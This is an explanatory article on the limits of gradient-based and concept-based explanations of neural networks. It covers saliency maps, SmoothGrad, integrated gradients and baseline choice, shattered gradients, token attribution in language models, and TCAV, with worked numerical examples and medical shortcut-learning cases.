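# Limits of gradient-based and concept-based explanations of what large neural networks learn

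## Gradients, activations and concepts

Gradient-based and concept-based explanations are two families of methods for describing what a trained neural network responds to. A gradient-based explanation gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for how strongly a small change in that part affects the output. A concept-based explanation relates the output to a property that a person can name and illustrate, such as stripes on an animal or the scanner that took an X-ray. Both belong to interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. This study is needed because engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes down the computation it produces.

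### A network as layers of numbers

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages, called layers. Each layer is made up of units, and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer's activations are computed from the previous layer's.

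Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, takes in a picture of 299 by 299 pixels. Near its end, the network produces 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 activations, and averaging each grid gives 2,048 numbers for the whole picture (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*). In the version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the last layer turns those numbers into a raw score, called a logit, for each of 1,000 classes, such as zebra. A final step converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer.

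A language model starts from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. Each token becomes a vector of *d* numbers, so a text of *T* tokens has a *d* by *T* table of activations at every layer. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons process each position separately. Each layer adds its results to the table, so the table after any layer is the original token vectors plus everything the layers so far have added. The model then uses the last position to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score for how well that token would come next.

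### The gradient, and where it stops explaining

Take a function of two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2. Raising x₁ by one while x₂ stays put raises f by 3, and raising x₂ by one lowers it by 2. The gradient is the list of these rates:

∇f = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂) = (w₁, w₂) = (3, −2)

The gradient of a linear function of two inputs is the same everywhere. It gives the effect of large changes as well as small ones, and when both inputs change at once, their effects add. The gradient fully describes how the output changes with the inputs, so no further explanation is needed.

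Neural networks are not like this, and on purpose. A stack of purely linear layers would collapse into a single linear layer, so designers put a bend between them, often the rectifier max(0, z), which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One rectifier is enough to spoil the simple picture. Consider

f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

This function rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.2 the gradient is (1, 1). At x₁ = x₂ = 1 it is (0, 0), so a reader who treated the gradient as a measure of importance would conclude that neither input matters. But if both inputs drop to zero, f falls from 1 to 0. If only one drops to zero, f stays at 1, so the inputs' separate effects no longer sum to their joint effect.

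What survives the bend is a local statement. For any function smooth enough around an input x, Taylor's theorem gives

f(y) = f(x) + ∇f(x) · (y − x) + remainder

where the remainder shrinks faster than the distance between y and x. Close to x, then, the function is nearly the flat plane that the gradient describes. How close is close enough depends on how sharply the function curves, and the gradient contains no information about that. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, observe that the more elaborate explanation methods also fall back on some linear stand-in for the network or for a part of it, because people find linear models with few terms easy to grasp. They describe the cost as a trade-off. The network itself is too complex to read, and any stand-in simple enough to read is no longer quite the network.

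### Sensitivity to inputs, dependence on properties

For an image classifier, the gradient of the zebra logit has one entry for every pixel. Coloring each pixel according to its entry produces a gradient map, also called a saliency map. Integrated gradients refines this method by averaging gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. All such methods are meant to show which inputs the output is sensitive to.

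Someone checking the classifier may well want to know instead whether the zebra logit depends on stripes. No single pixel is a stripe, and, as Li points out in *Detecting Concepts*, a chapter of an online textbook, the importance of a single pixel conveys little to anybody. An explanation built from input features can express only what those features allow. Each map also covers only one picture. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) imagine maps for two cat photographs, one with brighter ears than the other, and ask how important ears are to the class "cat". To answer that from maps, a reader would have to look through many pictures and form an impression.

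So there is a second question: which nameable property does the output depend on? Kim and colleagues frame it as a problem of translation. A network's state lives in a space they call E_m, whose axes are the machine's own numbers, pixel values and activations. People think in another space, E_h, whose axes are concepts such as "striped" or "curly". An interpretation is a function

g : E_m → E_h

from the machine's space to the human one. When g is linear, they speak of linear interpretability. Their own method specifies a concept by examples, say photographs of striped things set against random photographs. It finds a direction in a layer's activations that separates the two sets, then measures how the logit changes as the activations move that way. This is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. The gradient is still doing the work, but it now runs over activations and along a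 direction that a person has chosen.

Kim and colleagues did not expect g to be a complete translation. They say it may fail to explain parts of E_m and is bound to miss some human concepts. Parts of E_m may also have no counterpart in E_h. Barez and colleagues accordingly define a concept more broadly, as a reusable unit of information recognisable across contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. They note that researchers have hardly explored concepts that lack such a description. TCAV cannot look for these because its user must supply each concept's name and examples.

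### Encoded, used and learned

A layer encodes a concept if the concept can be read from the layer's activations, and the network uses the concept if its output depends on it. The two are easy to confuse because results from linear probes, the standard tool for detecting encoding, can look like evidence of use. To build a probe, researchers freeze the network, record a layer's activations on many inputs, and train a linear classifier to predict some property from the activations alone. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who called these classifiers probes, with an early and influential example.

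Medical imaging shows why the difference matters. Badgeley and colleagues gathered 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients and trained models to predict, from the image alone, whether the hip was broken, five facts about the patient, and 14 about how the hospital had handled the case. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly picked positive case above a randomly picked negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.78 for fractures and 1.00 for the model of scanner used. The scanner was also the largest source of variation in Inception-v3's 2,048 averaged activations, so the network clearly encoded it.

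The scanner used can help predict a fracture if, for example, the emergency department has its own machine. To test whether the fracture model used such information, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the test set so that broken and unbroken hips came from similar patients in similar circumstances. Matching on age and sex left the AUC at 0.76. When they also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls, it dropped to 0.67. When they added hospital variables, including the scanner, it dropped to 0.52, no better than chance. They concluded that these variables had been the main source of the model's predictions. Because the last step balanced all the hospital variables at once, the result doesn't show how much the scanner alone contributed. Another hip fracture model, by William Gale and colleagues, kept an AUC of 0.99 under the same kind of test, although its data offered fewer variables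 to match on.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several that researchers have found in medical models: the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, a surgeon's pen marks on skin, and the chest drains and left-right markers visible in X-rays. Finding such a feature in a model's activations does not show that the model relies on it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out for scanner, hospital and demographic information.

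Language research shows more clearly that a probe can extract a property the network does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for the task at hand. Being extractable is still necessary for being used, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues, because a network cannot use a property of its input that its activations do not carry. But a failed linear probe shows only that no linear rule recovers the property well, so the activations may still carry it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a curved probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

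A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network did not learn in training. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Rahbar (2026) probed three brain-scan networks of identical design for the site where each scan was made, a label that covers the scanner, its settings and the people the site recruited. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the deepest layer of a network trained on about 41,000 brain scans scored 0.948, and the same layer of an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.956. The scan itself, shrunk to a 12 × 12 × 12 block and probed without any network, scored 0.95. The site was therefore already decodable from the scans, and training did not make it more so. Rahbar compared only two trained networks with the untrained one, so the result does not rule out that training sometimes adds such information.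 But a high probe score can mislead if researchers have not run the same probe on an untrained network and on the raw input.

Showing that a network uses the information it encodes requires an intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information inside the network and checking whether later computations change as expected. They warn that after researchers disable one component of a language model, later components can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the component had no role. Taking the gradient along a concept's direction is a related test that takes less computation. It measures the effect of a vanishingly small change to the activations, which a probe cannot do. But it can miss a concept's influence, as with the bent function above, where the gradient was zero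 even though both inputs together decided the output.

### Judging an explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. An explanation can look right without being faithful. Suppose a gradient map for the hip model highlights the neck of the thigh bone. A radiologist would find that reassuring, but the map is unfaithful if the model's score in fact depends on traces left by the scanner. A map with bright patches in an empty corner of the film looks broken but may be accurate. Mucsányi and colleagues, who call this property soundness, describe grading explanations by human expectation as confirmation bias. Comparing a map with the image does not examine the network, so when a map looks odd, inspection alone cannot settle whether the method failed or the network learned something odd. The method is needed because the correct explanation is unknown,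 so there is usually nothing to check the map against.

Researchers instead use four kinds of evidence. Mathematical results establish what a method must or cannot do for every network that meets certain assumptions, but researchers must check separately whether real networks meet them. In experiments with a known answer, researchers design the setup so that they know the right explanation in advance, at least approximately. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers on photographs with captions written into them, then tested the classifiers on photographs without captions to see whether each had relied on the image or the caption. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a method, but a method that passes may still fail on a network that wasn't set up for the test. Studies of human readers measure whether people draw correct conclusions from an explanation or do a task better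 with it, so even a perfectly faithful explanation can do badly if nobody understands it. Measurements on large language models show whether findings from image classifiers carry over to much larger networks that work on text. Experimenters seldom know the right explanation for these models in advance, so they usually check an explanation by changing something inside the model and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

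## How gradient explanations are computed, and what happens as models grow

A forward pass runs a network from its input to its logits. A backward pass then computes the gradient, starting at one logit, working out how it depends on the last layer's activations, and applying the chain rule one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Each step reuses the weights and activations of the forward pass, so a complete gradient takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, however many inputs the network has. Changing each input slightly and rerunning the network each time would take 268,203 extra forward passes for one 299-by-299-pixel color picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a backward pass requires no change to the trained network.

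### Gradient maps and gradient times input

The plain gradient map for a class c at an image x is

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

where S_c is the logit of class c. An early example is *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). A color picture has a red, a green and a blue number at every pixel, so the gradient has three entries per pixel, and the 2013 method keeps the largest of the three after dropping their signs. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels then has 89,401 scores, which the software displays as brightness.

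How the gradients are displayed affects what a reader sees. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that dropping the signs gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign, although both are balls. They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the software caps those values, for instance at the 99th percentile, the map may be almost entirely black.

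Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input it belongs to:

a_i = x_i · ∂S_c(x)/∂x_i

For a linear function, this splits the output exactly. With the earlier f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (2, 1), the scores are 6 and −2, which add up to the output, 4. The plain gradient, (3, −2), does not reflect how much of each input is present.

Multiplying the gradient by the input tends to make image maps simpler and sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the image can appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there. And if black is coded as 0, every black pixel scores 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

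### Averaging over noisy copies

Plain gradient maps of photographs look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues thought this was probably because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, though they allowed that the network might really rely on scattered pixels. They took one photograph and moved in small steps toward a copy with so little added noise that a person could not tell the two apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. If derivatives vary that much between images that look identical, their values at any one image mean little.

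Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M_c(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel value range worked well, and that the maps changed little with more than 50 copies.

SmoothGrad averages the network's gradients over many noisy copies of an input x. Because the average of the gradients is also the gradient of the average output, with enough copies SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output at x is the original network's mean output over noisy copies of x. The blurring does no harm if the fluctuations it removes are meaningless, but it can also remove fine detail that the network's decision depends on.

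The evidence that SmoothGrad improves on the plain gradient was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. They had no correct maps to compare against, and they acknowledged that the sharpening might have some other cause. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise SmoothGrad adds pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, so part of the average comes from inputs that are not possible images. In a simple experiment, it puts the resulting noise at up to 12.62 percent.

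### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging over a small neighborhood does not help when the function is flat throughout it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network of one input and one rectifier:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This is the one-input version of the earlier bent function, and it is flat from x = 1 onward. At x = 2, the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives about 0.02, because only about 2 percent of the noisy copies fall on the sloped part. This is called saturation, which means the feature has already had its full effect, so a small change in it does not change the output.

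Integrated gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the real input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the distance from baseline to input. In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

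This agreement holds generally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives the total change in its value. For the two-input version at (1, 1), integrated gradients from (0, 0) assigns ½ to each input.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the straight line from baseline to input. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch from their baseline values to their real ones, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between these answers is somewhat subjective, but argue that the straight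 line is the natural path. Other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved uniqueness from other sets of assumptions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

The method has exposed faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they required, and found that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a network that screened molecules, the method gave several atoms identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbors. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

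Software approximates the integral with a sum over m points on the line, and each point needs its own backward pass. In the one-input example, five evenly spaced points give 0.8 instead of 1, and 101 points give 0.99. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference in output, so if they do not, m is too small.

### What the choice of baseline costs

Every score from integrated gradients is a comparison with a baseline, so a different baseline can give a different score. For the same one-input function at x = 2, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, a baseline of 1 gives 0, and a baseline of −1 gives 2. Each score is the correct change in output from its baseline, and the network does not determine which baseline is right.

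An input that equals its baseline value always scores zero, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit, so the black ball again disappears from the map. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, and note that an image of random noise meets both conditions as well as a black one does. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices: the average of the data, samples from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions and that researchers should report theirs with the map.

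Choosing a baseline is harder for text, because text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. A vector of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues used, does not correspond to any token. Some models have a mask token, which stands for a missing word during training, and a padding token, which fills up short texts. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the two as baselines. With 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 for a text made only of mask tokens and 1.12 for one made only of padding. With a single token, the outputs were 1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding, both far from zero.

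Mask tokens are available only for models trained with them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text and so learns to treat the mask as "no information here". An autoregressive model, which learns to predict each token from those before it, has no such token and has not learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The scores still sum to the correct total, but part of that total may reflect how the model reacts to an unfamiliar input.

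Averaging over many baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them but requires many more gradient evaluations. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty, compared a prompt with 128 baselines. It evaluated gradients at 512 points on the line from the prompt to each of 123 baselines and at 2,048 points for each of the other five. This took 73,216 evaluations, not counting earlier runs and checks.

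### What is intractable about gradients in a large model

Complexity theorists call a problem intractable when the computation needed to solve it grows extremely fast with the problem's size. Computing one gradient is not intractable in this sense, because the computation required grows roughly in proportion to that of running the model. "Intractable" can still describe several practical difficulties, each of which needs a different remedy.

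One difficulty with larger models is the number of gradient values to read. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) gives the width of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, as 3,072 numbers per token. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the gradient of a single logit has 30.7 million entries, which would take a person almost a year to read at one entry per second. At a width of 16,384, it would have about 164 million. Every layer has an activation table of the same size, so each layer a researcher includes adds as many derivatives again. A faster computer does not reduce the amount to read. Reading a sample of the entries does not help either, because a single coordinate of a token's vector seldom means anything to a person.

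The number of possible outputs is a separate difficulty. Each time a language model writes a token, it computes a new logit for every token in its vocabulary. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that all the logits at one position are linear functions of a single vector y, the model's final activations there. The gradient of any of these logits with respect to an input token's vector can therefore be computed from the Jacobian J_t, the table of derivatives of y with respect to that vector. But computing J_t takes one backward pass for each number in y. For Llama 3.2 3B, that means 3,072 backward passes, and the Jacobians for 10,000 tokens of text have about 94 billion entries in total.

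To avoid this, Liu and colleagues choose one direction v in the space of y and compute only vᵀJ_t, which takes a single backward pass for all tokens. The choice of v determines what the result explains. One choice explains the logit of a particular word. In a test on a small Llama model, the prediction that a person was "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" depended most on "the South". Another choice is the direction in which the whole set of next-token probabilities changes most easily, and a third explains the model's overall confidence.

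These choices can produce different explanations of the same prediction. A nudge that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a token can have a large effect on one logit and none on the prediction. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual measure of total change in the probabilities is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. It is therefore at its minimum at the real input, so its gradient there is zero for every token and can't be used to explain the prediction. They use its curvature instead.

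Path methods repeat the backward pass at every point on the path, and the number of points they need depends on how sharply the network's output curves along it. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, which they described as highly nonlinear. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which works with images of the digit 3, the error was below 1 percent of the change in output with 8 points. Language models seem to need more. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports that the error levelled off at around 500 points for models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families, and it used 1,000 for a Qwen model, which varied more. A few hundred backward passes are manageable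 for one prediction, but the computation grows quickly when a researcher wants to explain every token of a long answer or compare several baselines.

Gradients are local, so a language model's Jacobian has to be recomputed for every text, as Golden notes, which adds to the work. Even at the input where it was computed, multiplying the Jacobian by that input does not necessarily give the model's output. For example, Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), a nonlinear function used in language models, has a derivative of 1.09 at x = 2. Multiplying this by the input gives 2.18, but the function's actual value is 1.76.

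Golden gets around this by treating the nonlinear parts as constants for the text at hand. For Swish at x = 2, this fixes the sigmoid factor at 0.88, and 0.88 × 2 gives exactly the right output. He did the same to the normalization, activation and attention steps in several model families, and the resulting "detached" Jacobian reproduced the final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. But the detached Jacobian reproduces the output only at one point and doesn't capture how the output responds to changes in the input. If x rises from 2 to 2.1, Swish rises by 0.109. The ordinary derivative predicts 0.109, while the detached one predicts 0.088. The detached Jacobian is also valid only for the text used to compute it.

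Unlike a small change to a pixel's brightness, a small change to a token's vector usually produces a vector that doesn't belong to any token. A gradient for text therefore describes changes that no user could make by editing the text. The points on the straight line between a baseline and a real text have the same problem, so some variants of integrated gradients use other paths, as *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) explains.

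### Shattered gradients

The remaining difficulty is that gradients become noisier as networks get deeper. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 rectifiers per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually with the input. With 24 layers, it varied so erratically that its value at one input gave almost no information about its value at the next.

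They explained this by counting paths. The gradient of a rectifier network is a sum over all the paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that every rectifier along it is on. Because the weights are random and independent, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs resemble each other only through the paths that are on for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the units in a layer, and that a quarter are on for both inputs, as if each unit flipped a coin. Half of one input's active units are then also active for the other, and each layer halves the share of common paths. After L layers the correlation between the two gradients is

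1/2^L

or about 0.001 after 10 layers.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the gradient bypasses the rectifiers. In each layer, the bypass contributes 1 to the variance of the gradient and 1 to the covariance between the two inputs' gradients, while the route through the rectifiers contributes 1 and ½. The variance therefore grows by a factor of 2 and the covariance by a factor of 3/2, which makes the correlation

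(3/4)^L

This is 0.056 after 10 layers, which is better, but the decline is still exponential. The larger improvement came from combining skip connections with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of inputs, and with a factor β that shrinks what each layer adds. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. In a plain network that deep, it is indistinguishable from zero. They saw the same contrast between plain networks and those with skip connections when they measured gradients in image networks of up to 50 layers, using small photographs.

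The formulas for plain networks assume random weights, before any training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. The formulas also assume that the two inputs share only half their active units. By the same counting, if two inputs shared 99 percent of their active units in every layer, their gradients would still have a correlation of about 0.6 after 50 layers. These are good reasons not to conclude that gradient maps of trained networks are nearly useless, as they would be if similar inputs could have unrelated maps.

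The plain-network formula does not apply to transformers, because they have skip connections throughout. The milder formula cannot be carried over either, because transformers normalize each token's vector separately instead of normalizing across a batch, most use smooth functions in place of rectifiers, and they have attention, which the 2017 analysis did not include. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which explains models that combine images and text, cites gradient shattering as a cause of speckled maps and mentions fading or oscillating signals in deep transformers, but in a review of earlier methods. Direct measurements of the decay in trained transformers are hard to find. Smilkov and colleagues plotted fluctuating pixel derivatives from a trained network, but it was an image classifier, and the plots do not show that depth caused the fluctuations.

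### One score per token

Researchers usually make millions of derivatives readable by combining those that belong to the same token. For 10,000 tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, this turns 30.7 million numbers into 10,000, which a reader can view as colored text. One common method takes the length of each token's gradient vector, as Liu and colleagues do, or the square of that length. The other takes the dot product of the gradient with the token's vector, which is gradient times input summed over the coordinates. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses both.

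The gradient's length is proportional to the largest change in the chosen output that a small nudge of fixed size to the token's vector can produce. Because the length has no sign, it cannot distinguish a token that supports a prediction from one that opposes it. The nudge that produces the largest change may also point in a direction where no real token lies.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes integrated gradients for each coordinate of each token, then sums them with their signs intact. A positive total means the token pushed the model toward its output, and a negative total means it pushed the model away from it. Completeness still holds, so the token scores sum to the difference between the output with the prompt and the output with the prompt masked.

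But a sum can hide large effects that cancel. Suppose two tokens both have the vector (1, 1), and the gradient is (5, −5) for the first and (0.5, 0.5) for the second. The dot products are 0 and 1, so only the second token seems to matter. The gradients' lengths are 7.1 and 0.7, so the first token seems ten times as important. Neither score is wrong, but they rank the tokens in opposite orders.

Both scores also discard the direction of the gradient within the token's vector, and with it the information about which property of the token the output depends on. A token such as "banks" has a meaning, a grammatical number and perhaps a tone. The model may depend on any of these, but a score shows only how much the output depends on the token as a whole.

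## How testing with concept activation vectors works

In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a person picks a concept, such as "striped", and a class, such as zebra. The method then estimates the share of zebra pictures for which a small step toward "striped" in the network's activations would raise the zebra logit.

### From examples to a direction

The user collects concept examples, say 50 photographs of striped things, and random examples, say 50 arbitrary photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, so a user can test a concept that nobody had in mind when designing the network. The software runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. It then trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart, which means finding weights w and a constant b such that, as far as possible,

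w · a + b > 0 for concept examples, and w · a + b < 0 for random examples

where a is the vector of activations. The points at which w · a + b = 0 form a flat boundary, and w is its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Kim and colleagues take this normal, scaled to length 1 and pointing to the concept's side, as the concept activation vector (CAV).

Such a classifier can be too easy to fit. For an image network, the software joins a layer's grids of activations into one long vector. The last grids of Inception-v3 give a vector of 131,072 numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 100 points, however the user labels them. Two sets of random photographs therefore also produce a CAV, even though it doesn't represent any concept.

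Accuracy on held-out pictures is more informative. Kim and colleagues found that this accuracy was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colors, and rose toward the later layers for objects. They also sorted pictures by how closely their activations lined up with a CAV. Among pictures of stripes, the three closest to a CAV for "CEO" were pinstripes, perhaps because the concept examples showed people in suits.

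### A derivative along the concept

If the classifier does well on new pictures, the layer encodes the concept. To find out whether the zebra logit uses it, TCAV takes a derivative. Let h be the part of the network that computes the logit from the layer's activations a, and let v be the CAV. The conceptual sensitivity of an input is

∇h(a) · v = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε

The sensitivity is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. As Li explains, its sign depends only on the angle between the CAV and the gradient, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. The software obtains the gradient, ∇h(a), from a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. The gradient does not depend on the concept, so the software can reuse it for any number of CAVs at the same layer, with one more dot product for each.

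TCAV is still a gradient method. It explains predictions using concepts instead of pixels, but it measures sensitivity to each concept with the derivative of the logit. If the logit has saturated, the sensitivity is zero for every concept. A point a short way along the CAV also may not match the activations of any possible picture.

### Counting signs and testing the count

The sensitivity belongs to one input. To describe a whole class, Kim and colleagues count how often it is positive:

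TCAV score = (class inputs with positive sensitivity) / (all class inputs)

A score of 0.8 for "striped" and zebra means that a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra logit for 80 percent of the zebra pictures. The score ignores the size of the effect, so it does not mean that stripes supply 80 percent of the evidence. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a sensitivity of zero counts the same as a negative one. If half the zebra pictures have zero sensitivity because they are saturated and the other half have positive sensitivities, the score is 0.5, which a reader would take to mean that stripes make no difference. Schnoor and colleagues also trace much of the score's instability to this sharp cut at zero.

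Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, so any concept gets a score. To guard against meaningless scores, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random examples, typically 500 times. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, and discard the concept if it does not. In one layer, "dotted" got a high score for zebra but failed this test.

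The repetition is needed because a meaningless CAV does not reliably score near 0.5. If the gradients of all zebra pictures point roughly the same way, almost any direction will score close to 0 or close to 1. In the last layer before the logits, the logit is a linear function of the activations. The sensitivity is therefore the same for every input, as *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) notes, and the score can only be 0 or 1. Over many random sets, the high and low scores should roughly balance, while a real concept should keep scoring on the same side of 0.5.

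Many users run a smaller test. Li recommends at least 10 random sets and compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5. In an example that used Inception-v3 and 10 random sets, with 50 pictures per set, "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the test for the zebra class and "dotted" failed.

A score can pass the test by being consistent across runs, even if it is only slightly above or below 0.5. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 is 3.4 standard errors from 0.5 and would pass easily. The test also varies only the random examples, so if most of the striped photographs show animals, the CAV will partly represent animals in all 500 runs.

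### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations a₁ and a₂. Two concept examples give (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two random examples give (1, 1) and (2, 2). The network computes the class's logit as 2a₁ − a₁a₂, so the gradient is (2 − a₂, −a₁).

One way to find the concept's direction is to subtract the average of the random examples, (1.5, 1.5), from the average of the concept examples, (3.5, 1.5). The difference is (2, 0), which has the direction (1, 0). Another way is to train a maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its boundary is the line a₁ − a₂ = 1, and its normal is (1, −1)/√2. The class has four inputs:

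| Activations | Gradient of the logit | Sensitivity along (1, 0) | Sensitivity along (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, −3) | 1 | 2.83 |
| (2, 3) | (−1, −2) | −1 | 0.71 |
| (4, 1.5) | (0.5, −4) | 0.5 | 3.18 |
| (1, 0.5) | (1.5, −1) | 1.5 | 1.77 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive along the difference of means, so the TCAV score is 0.75, while all four are positive along the normal to the classifier's decision boundary, which gives a score of 1. The network, layer, examples and class inputs are the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes entirely from how the direction was estimated.

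The concept does not change the average of a₂, which is 1.5 in both the concept and random sets. The classifier still gives a₂ weight because a₁ and a₂ rise together within each set. Subtracting a₂ cancels that shared variation, so a₁ − a₂ is 2 for both concept examples and 0 for both random ones, which helps the classifier recognise the concept. But lowering a₂ always raises this logit, whatever happens to a₁, and the score of 1 includes that effect.

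Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe the same problem in real networks. They call anything in the activations unrelated to the concept a distractor, and show that a classifier's weights adjust to distractors to separate the sets. The weights also depend on units of measurement. If the concept's signal is a thousand times larger than everything else, the classifier needs only a tiny weight on it, so the normal can deviate from the concept's direction. In their two-dimensional example, the logit did not depend on the concept. The difference of means correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, while the sensitivity from the classifier's normal changed with the direction of the distractor.

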